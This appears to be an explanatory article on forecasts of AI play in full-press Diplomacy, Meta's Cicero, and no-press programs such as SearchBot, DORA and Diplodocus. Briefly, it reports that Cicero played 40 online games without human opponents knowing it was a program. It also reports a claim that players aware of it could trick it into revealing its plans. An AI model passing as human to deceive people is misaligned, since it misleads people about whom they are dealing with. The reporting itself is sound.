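# Forecasts of AI play in full-press Diplomacy, and what Cicero and later language models did

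## The rules of Diplomacy and the skills it tests

Researchers and players long expected that it would be many years before computers could play Diplomacy well. In this board game, seven players negotiate with each other in private. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played it well against people, negotiating in written English. The question is how far that result contradicted the forecasts.

### Board, orders and endings

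Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, and each player runs one of seven great powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Players draw lots for the powers, and this is the only element of chance in the sixth edition of the rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). Everyone can see every unit on the map.

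The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres, the other six powers start with three each, and the remaining twelve are neutral. Players usually capture the neutral centres in the first few moves. After that, a player can grow only by taking a centre from another player.

Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. On every turn the players talk, secretly write one order for each of their units, and then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. Centres change hands only after the Fall turn, when a power takes any centre one of its units occupies. Players then add or remove units to match the number of centres they control.

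All players move at the same time, so even the purely military side of the game involves guesswork. A player with one spare army and two threatened centres has to choose which to cover, and an opponent who can predict the choice will attack the other. The number of options is also enormous. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an average of 26 valid orders per unit. A player may command up to 17 units, so the number of possible combinations of orders for one player on one turn often exceeds 10²⁰.

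A player wins outright (a "solo") by controlling 18 centres, a majority, at the end of a Fall turn. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) notes that draws are common among experienced players because the others will often work together to stop anyone from reaching 18. All surviving players must agree to a draw. A game can also stop at a turn or time limit, and under the rulebook the player with the most centres then wins.

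### One attack on Munich

All units have a strength of one, and only one unit can occupy a province. When equal forces meet, no unit moves, so a unit needs support from another to push out one that stays put. Backstabbr's *How To Play*, a guide from a website for online Diplomacy, works through a supported attack from Bohemia on Munich. If the supporting army were Italian, the attacker would have to persuade Italy to help, which is why players spend so much of the game talking.

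Suppose Austria has an army in Bohemia, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Tyrolia, which borders both provinces. If Austria attacks Munich without support, the attack fails because each side has a strength of one, and all three armies stay where they are.

Now suppose Austria persuades Italy to help. Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support the move from Bohemia to Munich. The attack has a strength of two against one, so the German army must retreat or disband, and Austria's army enters Munich, a supply centre.

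In the last version, Italy makes the same promise but orders its army to hold. The attack is again one against one, so it fails, and Austria learns of the betrayal only when the players read out their orders. Italy could do more damage by attacking Vienna, an Austrian home centre that also borders Tyrolia. If Austria trusted its ally and left Vienna empty, the Italian army can move in, and on a Fall turn Austria loses the centre. Players use the word "stab" for an attack on someone who was counting on peace or help.

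Italy also takes a risk. A supporting unit gives up its move for the turn, and the support counts only if it matches the order the other player actually wrote. If Austria asks for support into Munich and then sends its army elsewhere, Italy's unit has wasted its turn.

Germany would benefit from learning of the plan in advance. It could order an army in Berlin to support Munich, which would make the fight two against two and save the province. Or it could ask France to attack Tyrolia from Piedmont. An attack on a supporting unit cancels its support even if the attack fails, unless it comes from the province under assault. Italy can therefore reveal the plan to Germany in return for a favor as easily as it can carry it out, and Austria has to consider whether Italy has told Germany.

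Renegade Game Studios' rulebook lets players say anything they like during negotiations and does not bind them to any agreement, even a written one. In one of its diagrams, Russia promises to leave Prussia but holds there, blocking a German army and the fleet behind it. The website Backstabbr deliberately accepts impossible orders, according to its *FAQ*, so that a player who has let down an ally can claim the order was a mistake.

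Players have to trust someone, because a power that never gets support will rarely take a defended province from a competent neighbour. They therefore have to judge which promises will hold. This judgement is partly tactical. Austria, for example, can rely more on Italy's promises when Germany threatens them both and when Austria has an army in Vienna. It also depends on reading the other players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that introduced Cicero, identifies two dangers for a program: other players may break their word, and they may not believe the program when it tells the truth.

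### Press, and how much time there is for it

Players call their messages "press". In full-press Diplomacy, the standard form, any player can send private messages to any other. In no-press Diplomacy, also known as gunboat, players cannot send messages. The website vDiplomacy also lists public press, in which every player can read every message, so players cannot plan together in secret.

Alliances still form in no-press games, where a player can signal friendship by leaving a neighbour alone or by supporting the neighbour's units unasked. But these signals don't convey specific plans. Italy would have to guess that Austria's army in Bohemia was about to attack Munich that turn, and support for any other move would have no effect. Players still need to cooperate in no-press games, but they lose the easiest way to arrange it and can't lie to each other in messages.

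Full-press games differ a great deal in how much time they allow for talking. The rulebook gives players 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 before each later one. For the 2025 world championship, which is played face to face, the North American Diplomacy Federation's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024) set 15 minutes a turn for the game years 1901 to 1903, 12 minutes for 1904 to 1907 and 10 after that, with two minutes of silence for writing orders.

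Live games online are faster still. A reply to gnuvag (2020) in *Live game settings*, on the site webDiplomacy, said that phases normally last five minutes in no-press games and seven or ten in full-press games. Cicero's league played full-press games in a format known as blitz, which allowed only five minutes per phase, or 50 seconds for each of the six other players if shared equally. Its games finished within two hours.

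Correspondence games are much slower. On Backstabbr the first turn lasts a week by default, and later turns typically take a day or two. *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator* (Carter, 2026) describes playing both a slow game on that site and a six-hour game in a café. Online, Carter had time to word messages carefully and caught several lies by comparing what different leaders said. In the café, players went off in pairs and trios, everyone could see who was talking to whom, and a glance across the room could mean that an alliance had changed.

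That is one player's account, but it fits the view of Bakhtin and colleagues on the Cicero team, who wrote that players typically negotiate in more detail, and over more complex plans, when they have more time. A good result in blitz is therefore evidence about short written exchanges under pressure, but it doesn't show how well the result carries over to a week of cross-checked letters or a conversation in a corridor.

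### Score shares and the 14.3% baseline

Since so many games end without a solo, anyone who wants to compare players needs a way to divide the credit. Gray and colleagues describe two common systems. Draw-size scoring gives every survivor an equal share. Sum-of-squares scoring rewards size: if player *i* finishes with *C*ᵢ centres, the player's share is

*C*ᵢ² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²).

The 2025 world championship used a points system instead. When a game ended without a solo, each survivor received 10 points per centre and an equal share of a 60-point pool. A sole leader received another two points per centre. The table applies all three systems to an invented game that ends with four survivors.

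| Centres at the end | Draw-size share | Sum-of-squares share | 2025 championship points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 44.4% | 159 |
| 10 | 25% | 30.9% | 115 |
| 8 | 25% | 19.8% | 95 |
| 4 | 25% | 4.9% | 55 |

The scoring system affects how people play. Under draw-size scoring, the smallest survivor does as well as the largest, so survival is worth a lot and the leader gains by eliminating another player before agreeing to a draw. Sum-of-squares scoring gives the leader a reason to keep taking centres even when a solo is out of reach. At the championship, a solo was worth 400 points, far more than any drawn position in the table.

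When scores are shares, the seven players' scores add up to 100% in every game, and a solo winner gets all of it. The average score is therefore one seventh, or 14.3%, regardless of the players' skill. Seven equally skilled players would each approach that average over many games if they rotated through the countries, some of which have better starting positions than others.

A player who averages 20% leaves 80% for the other six, or 13.3% each. That player's average is therefore 1.4 times the baseline of 14.3% but 1.5 times the opponents' average.

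### Why practice against oneself is not enough

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by repeatedly making that prediction. This training rewards plausible messages, whether or not they serve a good plan.

An imitation policy applies the same idea to moves. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given position. Researchers make an imitation policy by adjusting the rule until it gives high probability to the moves people chose in recorded games, including their errors. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) observes that such models have played worse than the people they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy.

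Self-play can train a program without human records. The program plays against copies of itself, and the training makes choices that led to good results more likely in later games. This method has a firm mathematical basis in one class of games, two-player zero-sum games. In these games, one player's gain is always an equal loss for the other, so the players have nothing to negotiate about.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this class has a fixed value *v*:

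max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

Here *x* and *y* are the two players' strategies, which may include random choices, and *u* is the first player's expected gain. The first player has a strategy that guarantees an expected gain of at least *v* whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that limits that gain to at most *v*. In rock-paper-scissors *v* is zero, and a player guarantees it by choosing each option at random with equal probability. Suitable self-play algorithms converge on strategies of this kind. In a balanced game, the finished program will not lose on average to any opponent, even one with odd habits, although it has practised only against itself.

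Full Diplomacy is also zero-sum across all seven players, as Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2021, but the guarantee does not apply to it. Austria and Italy can both gain at Germany's expense, and how much Austria gains depends on whether Italy cooperates as Austria expects. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face a simpler version of this problem. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. A program that trains with copies of itself will settle on one side and pass them safely. It will crash every time it meets people who keep to the other side, and more practice with its copies would only reinforce the habit.

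Bakhtin and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a program learning to communicate from scratch, through self-play alone, would almost certainly not arrive at English. Unlimited computing power would not change that. The same is true of wordless conventions, such as reading an unrequested support order as an offer of friendship. In seven-player no-press games, self-play without human data did perform badly against human-like opponents.

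Self-play can still succeed where the theorem does not apply, as it did in poker with more than two players, where it reached superhuman strength. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this may be because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. In Diplomacy a player can hardly win without cooperating, so a full-press program has to learn from human games how to use language and what a promise commits a player to. It then has to find better moves than the human players did.

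## What was predicted before Cicero, and by whom

The case for expecting a long wait was roughly that nobody wins full-press Diplomacy without persuading other players and earning some of their trust, which takes a near-human understanding of language. On this view, computers were many years from having that understanding, and so from playing the full game well.

This argument is a reconstruction made from parts that different people supplied, some only after Cicero had played. Some parts have much better support than others.

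The claim about persuasion is the most secure. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann, computer scientists who began building a Diplomacy program in the 1980s, made it in *Designing and building a negotiating automated agent* (1995). They called the capacity to negotiate, convince, and keep or break promises "an essential ingredient in good play". Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, longtime critics of exaggerated claims about AI, described the game similarly in *What does Meta AI's Diplomacy-winning Cicero mean for AI?* (2022), and added that it had been a recognised challenge for AI for at least fifty years. They wrote just after Meta's announcement, so their essay is evidence of the game's reputation and not a forecast.

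The claim that persuasion requires near-human language is harder to attribute to anyone. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's creators, came close to making it in the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*. He said that even in 2019, the idea of an AI that could negotiate with people in natural language "felt like science fiction". Brown clearly thought that language made the game much harder, but he didn't say that a program would have to understand English as well as a person does.

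Diplomacy players talk mostly about who will move where, who will support whom, and whom to believe. A program might play adequately if it could competently discuss only those things. Since the 1980s, researchers had been building programs that bargained over such plans.

Only Brown gave a figure that put the necessary understanding many years away, and he gave it in retrospect.

### Programs that negotiated before language models

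Danny Loeb's 1995 history of Diplomacy programs begins with a legend that a program took part in the first game played by post, in 1963, and was eliminated by the third game year. In 1982 the publisher Avalon Hill sold a computer version of Diplomacy, but it mainly ran the game for human players and could hardly play it.

Kraus and Lehmann's 1988 paper, *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment*, described a far more ambitious program, which could make proposals to other powers and answer theirs. Diplomat evaluated plans that other players suggested before reacting to them, and assessed how those players stood with each other. It also chose intermediate goals, which it had to explain to possible allies or hide from them. In the attack on Munich described earlier, such a program, playing Austria, could propose the plan to Italy, and it would have reason to consider first how well Italy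 was getting on with Germany.

The basic unit of negotiation was a suggestion, a plan that the other side could accept or reject. Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann called suggestions the main way to try to convince another agent to act. They compared their problem with earlier work on labour disputes, where a mediator could help the two sides settle. Diplomacy has no mediator or binding promises, and players must also consider coalitions among the other players. The researchers wrote that their system still negotiated successfully with human partners.

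In 1995, Kraus and Lehmann reported that the program Diplomat "consistently played better than human players". Loeb called it very good, said that it negotiated like a human, and considered it the first serious attempt at the problem. Taken at face value, these statements mean that a computer was beating people at Diplomacy, with negotiation, 27 years before Cicero.

There are good reasons to treat the claims about Diplomat with some caution. "Human players" could mean beginners or champions, and it is unclear how many games they played. By 2009, other researchers were describing Diplomat more modestly, as a program that had reasonable strategy and negotiation and could win games with press against people. Brown knew that AI research on Diplomacy went back to the 1980s, and he still regarded beating people at it in natural language as science fiction. He and the Diplomat team could both be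 right, because exchanging proposals is a much narrower activity than free conversation.

Diplomat nevertheless weakens the case for expecting a long wait. If it did bargain successfully with people, computers could do some useful persuasion decades before any had a near-human command of language.

Few later programs followed Diplomat in negotiating. Many of them ran on DAIDE, a shared software environment that lets Diplomacy programs play each other. DAIDE arranges messages in levels, from proposals of alliance at level 10 to explanations at level 130. In 2009, twenty years after Diplomat, few programs used even level 10.

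Dave de Jonge and colleagues then tested directly whether negotiation helped a program to win. In 2018 they reported on two Diplomacy contests they had run in 2017 and 2018 as part of an annual competition for bargaining software. The programs offered each other deals in a fixed format, so they did not have to produce or understand English. The deals consisted of orders that a player would commit to and provinces that players would stay out of. None of the entries did significantly better than a baseline program that did not negotiate.

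Anyone who knew of this result in 2019 had a reason to be pessimistic about full-press Diplomacy, but the result doesn't fit the argument about language very well. The entrants could already express useful deals and understand the ones they received. They lacked a good way of choosing which deals to offer and accept, and better English would not have given them one.

### Noam Brown's decade

Before he worked on Diplomacy, Brown had already seen experts underestimate a machine at poker. In January 2017, a program he had helped build beat four top professionals in a long match, and players told his team that they had not thought such a margin possible.

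By 2019 Brown was looking for another game. He said on the podcast No Priors that people were suggesting Hanabi, a cooperative card game, Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret killers among them, and Settlers of Catan, a board game about building and trade. Brown thought these were too timid, and reckoned that five people could crack Catan in a year. OpenAI had just released GPT-2, a language model that he found "mind blowing", and programs had recently beaten strong human players at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

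Brown wanted a problem that would need fundamentally new techniques and couldn't be solved by scaling up existing ones. His team asked which game would be the hardest for an AI and chose Diplomacy. Other groups were making progress on the no-press game at the time, and it would have been safer to master that first, but the team went straight for the full game in natural language. Brown admitted that the risk had scared him a little.

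The famous ten-year forecast comes from a news article published just after Cicero appeared. In *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), reprinted by USC ICT, a research institute at the University of Southern California, Brown recalls that when he started in 2019, he thought success would take a decade, or until about 2029.

Brown reported this from memory, just after succeeding. People are poor at remembering what they used to expect, and a researcher who has just solved a problem, even an honest one, has some reason to recall it as having looked very hard. It is also unclear what Brown in 2019 would have counted as success. Doing well in short online games is much easier than beating champions who have a day to consider each turn. "A decade" may have been a considered estimate or just a way of saying "a very long time".

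Brown's team chose Diplomacy in 2019 because it looked hard. Since they chose it before anyone knew the outcome, this is good evidence that Brown expected great difficulty. It is only weak evidence that he expected the work to take ten years, because someone who expected five would probably have made the same choice. Brown also said that the team thought the goal was worth pursuing even while it seemed like science fiction, which suggests that they saw some chance of reaching it early.

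Brown also described a short-term expectation that proved wrong. Before Cicero entered its league, the team worried that the other players would recognise it as a program within five games, or even two, and hoped to get through perhaps ten before word spread. Cicero played all 40 games without being found out. This is also a recollection, but it is more specific than the ten-year estimate and concerns a finished program that the team had been able to talk to.

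Cicero sometimes wrote strange messages. Brown suggested that people who read one assumed the writer was stupid, distracted or drunk, and that a computer was far down their list of possibilities. If he is right, a program doesn't need flawless English to pass as human in an online game, because players are used to odd messages from each other.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's 2025

The best example of a Diplomacy forecast published before Cicero is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), dated 6 August 2021. *What 2026 looks like* describes the next five years of AI as a story, one year at a time. In its entry for 2025, AIs play Diplomacy "as well as human experts", after years of gradual progress. Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

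He predicted that developers would take a giant model already trained on text and other kinds of data and make it one component of a larger system with many learned parts. They would then train the whole system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Diplomacy was his example of a broader prediction that language models would become agents that pursue goals.

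The forecast had a date, a standard of play and a method, but Kokotajlo might have named a different year if someone had asked him in 2021 only about Diplomacy. He told the magazine editor Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been trying to find a plausible continuation for each year of the story and was not confident of every item. Each year also built on the invented events of the years before it.

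Soon after Cicero appeared, he acknowledged in a comment on his own essay that AI success at Diplomacy had come sooner than he expected, though in a less generalisable way. Meta had built Cicero for this game alone, whereas in his story a broadly capable system learned Diplomacy as one of many skills. By the time he wrote this, he also expected AI as a whole to advance somewhat sooner than he had before.

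He later became more critical of Cicero. In 2025 he wrote that it could not win against human experts who knew it was an AI. By then people had set ordinary chatbots to play Diplomacy, and he guessed that these would probably lose to such experts too. But, in keeping with his original forecast, he thought they would start winning if developers could give them a great deal of reinforcement learning on games against people.

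A year later he told Collier that his broader expectation, that developers would turn language models into agents by training them on games, was "totally wrong". They had used mathematics, coding and web research instead. In the same interview he called Cicero's result "kind of cheating", because it matched people only when they did not know they were playing a program. As he remembered it, Meta had kept Cicero anonymous because its tests suggested that people who knew they were playing a program could trick it into giving everything away.

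Cicero's developers gave other reasons. Brown said that people behave differently when they know a bot is in the game. They would have spent their time trying to identify it, he said, and the experiment would have become a Turing test. One developer, replying to critics on the AI discussion forum LessWrong, wrote that the team had designed Cicero for anonymous games and that it would have to play less predictably if everyone knew which player it was. Kokotajlo's version of Meta's motive is therefore doubtful. But his complaint about the result doesn't depend on the motive, since forty anonymous games can't show how Cicero would do against experts who knew what it was.

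In 2025, Scott Alexander assessed Kokotajlo's whole essay in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote, and then listed the exceptions. One was Diplomacy, where AI first beat humans in late 2022, not 2025. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he was helping Kokotajlo with *AI 2027*, the new forecast that the post introduced. Favouritism is not much of a worry here, though, since he counted this prediction as a miss.

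Alexander also graded Kokotajlo on whether AI would beat humans, although Kokotajlo had written about AI playing as well as human experts. Cicero finished in the top 10% of league players who had played more than one game, in a fast format and under an assumed identity. Kokotajlo's date was too late if that counts as expert play. But if expert play means competing evenly with strong players who know they are facing a machine, Cicero did not meet the standard in 2022, and Alexander should not have used its result to count the date as a miss.

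### The errors in years

Meta (2022) announced Cicero on 22 November 2022. The table treats that as the date of the event, which is generous to Cicero for the reasons just given. Most of the figures are ranges because Brown is known only to have started in 2019 and Kokotajlo named only a year.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date | How early Cicero was | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
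| Brown, as recalled in 2022 | 2019 | about 2029 | 6.1 to 7.1 years | 10 years | 2.9 to 3.9 years |
| Kokotajlo | 6 August 2021 | 2025 | 2.1 to 3.1 years | 3.4 to 4.4 years | 1.3 years |

Kokotajlo's forecast was off by far fewer years, but he also had less room for error because he made it about two years later, when language models had improved a good deal. Both forecasters expected a wait about three times as long as the real one, so their errors were nearly the same relative to the time remaining. This may well be a coincidence, since there are only two forecasts and one was recalled from memory.

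A LessWrong contributor was more optimistic than either. Commenting on a new no-press program in June 2020, they wrote that natural-language Diplomacy "surely can't be too much more difficult" given the progress in language models. That was almost two and a half years before Meta's announcement, and the optimism was broadly justified. But the comment gave no date and could have described success in 2022 or in 2026, so we can't calculate its error.

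Very few predictions beyond these three are on record. No expert survey, forecasting-site question or public bet on full-press Diplomacy from before November 2022 has been found. When Kokotajlo published his essay, another reader replied with a detailed list of his own predictions up to 2026, which covered bar exams, medical diagnosis and hacking, among other things, but did not mention Diplomacy.

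Reactions to Cicero's results don't show what people had predicted. Yoram Bachrach, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the game, told the reporter of an article reprinted by USC ICT that the results were "spectacular", but people praise work they expected as well as work they didn't. The same article mentions that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had its own programme to master Diplomacy. The agency evidently thought the problem was hard enough to deserve public money and tractable enough to be worth trying, but we can't infer from this when it expected a solution.

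Claims about what "the field" expected therefore deserve caution. After Cicero's release, a LessWrong commenter wrote that both its makers and forecasters had thought in 2019 that it would take until 2029. For the makers, this matches Brown's recollection, but there is no comparable evidence for the forecasters. Most AI researchers would quite possibly have agreed with Brown, but apparently nobody asked them.

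### Whether anyone should have been surprised

Commenters on LessWrong argued about this at length after the paper came out, and some said they were surprised. One had thought full-press Diplomacy was significantly harder than the no-press game because of its politics, but now guessed that it wasn't.

Others thought the excitement was misplaced. One commenter pointed out that Meta had been working publicly on Diplomacy for more than a year and had built a complicated, specialised system, apparently without new techniques. On this view, Cicero showed little about AI progress in general, though it did suggest that the game was a bit easier than people had supposed, and perhaps that even experts didn't need to backstab much.

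The commenter who had been optimistic in June 2020 was also unsurprised, but drew a broader lesson. This commenter believed in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks keep gaining abilities as developers give them more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Language models and no-press programs were both improving quickly in 2020. The gap between ordinary and excellent human play is small compared with the distance the programs had already covered, so they could be expected to cross it soon. The commenter thought that specialists had missed this because they were too close to the remaining technical problems to see the general trend.

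A safety researcher in the same discussion had not been surprised either, but disagreed about the reason. Cicero's designers had joined several specialised components by hand rather than simply scaling up one large network. That seemed to fit at least as well with Gary Marcus's view that scaling alone is yielding diminishing gains and that progress will come from combining different methods.

The believer in scaling had two answers. The first was that the optimistic 2020 comment came from someone thinking about scaling at the time, not from Marcus. The second was that Cicero's networks would have been among the largest ever trained only three years earlier, and that the program needed 80 CPU cores and eight GPUs to play. The elaborate filters that checked its messages, the most obviously hand-built part, removed only 15.5% of them.

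The safety researcher replied that either theory could explain Cicero after the fact, and that it was a clear victory for neither. This seems right. A prediction made in advance deserves more credit than a later explanation, but a single undated remark is weak evidence of forecasting skill. We also can't tell from the size of the networks how much of Cicero's success came from scale and how much from how its designers combined the parts.

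The most useful point in the debate came from the believer in scaling, who observed that Diplomacy is a niche game with no commercial importance and saw no reason why anyone had to solve it before 2030. It was surprising that Meta had paid for the work for so long. Forecasting progress on a game like this is largely a matter of predicting whether anyone will make the effort. Asking what would happen if a major laboratory tried doesn't remove the difficulty, because laboratories tend not to report their failures, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts there have been.

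Brown's account supports this. His team left Catan alone because it looked easy, so a forecaster who correctly judged its difficulty could still have been wrong about the date. Luck also played a part. Brown told No Priors that the Diplomacy project would never have happened without an agreement with webDiplomacy, which supplied about 50,000 games with their messages. Another popular site had been deleting its records to save space, and others refused to share theirs. A forecaster could not have predicted from trends in AI research whether the team would get the data.

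This excuses Kokotajlo more than Brown. Kokotajlo had to guess what other people would work on, although Meta's no-press research was already public when he wrote. Brown was on a well-funded team and knew it was going to try. If he remembers his estimate accurately, he misjudged how hard the problem was or how quickly the tools would improve.

Those two mistakes are difficult to tell apart. One commenter said that whenever a program reaches a milestone early, people should conclude both that AI is moving faster than they thought and that the milestone was easier than they thought. *On the Diplomacy AI*, an essay published soon after the announcement, describes a normal pattern in which a breakthrough arrives unexpectedly and the details then show that someone has worked out why this version of the problem was easier than it looked. Cicero's version was anonymous online play with five-minute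 turns. Part of the original argument may therefore have been right. Perhaps computers in 2022 still lacked a near-human understanding of language, and this form of Diplomacy didn't require one.

One commenter noted that Cicero arrived years before the date in Kokotajlo's story. Another replied that Meta had not done what Kokotajlo described, since it had combined several small models in a way that suited only this game. In the same discussion, one commenter expected someone to drop the special-purpose parts and use a more general model "in the next year or two", which meant by the end of 2024.

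## Bots that played without talking, 2019 to 2022

Programs could handle much of Diplomacy before any of them could hold a conversation about it. Between 2019 and 2022, no-press programs went from beating other programs to matching strong human players. Researchers also found that a program could become very good by playing itself and still do badly in a game against several people.

### Imitation, then search

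Until 2019 the best Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, a neural network trained instead to imitate human players. The paper's dataset contained 156,468 human games, without the private messages that players had exchanged in about two thirds of them. DipNet took in the board and the previous turn's orders, then chose orders for its units one at a time, so each choice could take account of the earlier ones. It matched a human player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time.

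DipNet's opponents were all programs, the strongest being Albert, the best hand-written one. A single DipNet won 28.9% of 208 games against six copies of Albert, while a single Albert won 5.8% of 278 games against six DipNets. DipNet was a big advance on the older programs, but these results gave little indication of how it would do against people.

Paquette and colleagues also measured how much players helped each other. They called a support order for another player's unit effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. In human games, about one support order in seven went to another player's unit, whether or not the players could send private messages. But 23.6% of these orders were effective in full-press games, about three times the 7.7% in no-press games, which gives a rough idea of what is lost when players can't talk.

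The team then had DipNet practise against itself. Its rating hardly changed, but the practice seemed to make it a worse partner, with its effective support for other players falling from 10.2% to 5.3%.

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind had more success with self-play in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). They first trained a network to imitate human players. On each turn, their program sampled plausible sets of orders, tried each set against sampled moves by the other players, and picked the one with the best average result. The researchers then trained the network to copy these improved choices and repeated the process. The new programs convincingly beat DipNet, but the researchers wrote in June 2020 that in no-press Diplomacy "AIs are far weaker than human players".

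That was out of date within four months, because in October 2020 Gray and colleagues at Facebook's research laboratory presented SearchBot. They trained a network to imitate human players on 46,148 games from webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings, and added a search that looked one turn ahead. SearchBot listed the most likely sets of orders for every player, then simulated the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it made a set of orders more probable if the player would have gained by choosing it. It did this for all seven players at once, so its own plan and its predictions of the others' plans adjusted to each other. It valued an outcome by letting the imitation network play on for two or three turns and estimating the final scores from there.

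SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, mostly with a day for each turn. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, against the baseline of 14.3%. It won 16 games outright, drew 43 and lost 57, and ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players. The team kept fixing and improving the program during the three months of play, so the score combines results from several versions.

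Much of this strength came from the search. The researchers invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 world championship, to play alone against six copies of a program and look for weaknesses. Over 35 games against each program, their score averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation network without search, and 5.7% against the full SearchBot.

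SearchBot was less reliable near the end of a game. When one player was about to win and the others had to unite, it sometimes kept attacking the players whose help it needed. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of its games and scored them from two to ten out of ten. The lowest score was for a game in which SearchBot, playing France, defended well for years but then let another player win because it kept attacking Germany.

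### What a program learns from its own copies

SearchBot relied on human games both to propose its own orders and to predict those of other players. In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA without human games. DORA started with two untrained networks, one to estimate the players' final scores from a position and one to propose orders. It played against itself, using a search similar to SearchBot's on every turn, and training adjusted both networks to match the search's results.

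A program that learns from scratch can easily overlook a good move among the many legal ones. In one game against a person, an early version playing France had an army in Tyrolia that looked safe. Austria had more than four million valid combinations of orders, and only two would drive the army out. Human players soon spotted them. The team therefore had DORA test variations on promising moves by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units.

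The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. They recruited five of webDiplomacy's top players of this version, including the one ranked first, and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked. In 26 official games DORA scored 87%, or 78% after the researchers adjusted for luck in its random choices. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which players consider much harder to play.

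DORA was superhuman at this version, defeating the best human players available. But a program the team trained solely to exploit it won 90.5% of its games against DORA. DORA had only approximated the strategy that von Neumann's theorem guarantees exists.

The team also trained a version of DORA for the seven-player game, again without human data. In each test, one program played against six copies of another, so the baseline was still 14.3%. The table includes a variant that first learned from human games and then played against itself.

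| Lone program | Six opponents | Lone program's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Variant started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Variant started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did not do well among six copies of DORA, and DORA did not beat six copies of SearchBot, so the results can't be explained by one bot simply being stronger. The most revealing games were between two versions of DORA. The same method had produced both, from different random starting points, yet each did very badly among copies of the other.

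Bakhtin and colleagues attributed this to the need for two allies to coordinate on who attacks and who supports. In the earlier example, either Austria's army in Bohemia or Italy's in Tyrolia could attack Munich with the other's support. If copies of a program have settled on Italy attacking, this works whenever they play each other.

A program may be used to Italy attacking Munich with Austria's support, while its human ally is used to the reverse. If the program plays Italy, both armies attack without support and Munich holds. If they swap countries, both armies offer support and neither attacks. Either convention works equally well if both players follow it. The problem doesn't arise in the two-player variant, France against Austria, because there are no allies.

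Starting from human games did not fully solve the problem, because the longer these programs practised against themselves, the worse they did against opponents that played like people. The variant in the table scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. The researchers had also restricted its practice games to orders proposed by a network trained on human play. When they let the proposals change as well, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%.

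### Keeping practice close to human play

The remedy was to let a program practise against itself but penalise it for departing too far from human play. This is the idea behind piKL, a planning method that Cicero also used. In October 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into the training of a new program, Diplodocus. They trained it much as DORA had been trained, but used a fixed imitation policy to pull every player's choices towards human ones.

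Diplodocus varied the strength of the pull toward human play. In its simulations, it modeled the other players as a mixture of types, some who kept closely to human habits and some who mostly chose whatever scored best. It used a weak pull for its own moves, so it could exploit human habits without sharing all of them. Of the two versions, Diplodocus-High stayed closer to human play in training than Diplodocus-Low.

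They tested both in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Turns lasted five minutes. The organisers paid people by the hour, not by results, to discourage them from colluding. DORA also took part, as did BRBot, a program trained to do as well as possible against the imitation policy. The table gives one standard error after each score.

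| Player | Games | Average score | Rank by Elo rating, out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA did about as well as an average participant, which is a poor result for a method that had beaten the world's best at the two-player game. It scored 14 points below Diplodocus-High, with a standard error of about five points on the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The main difference in training was that the team pulled Diplodocus-High towards human play, so this is good evidence that doing so fixed most of the weakness seen in DORA.

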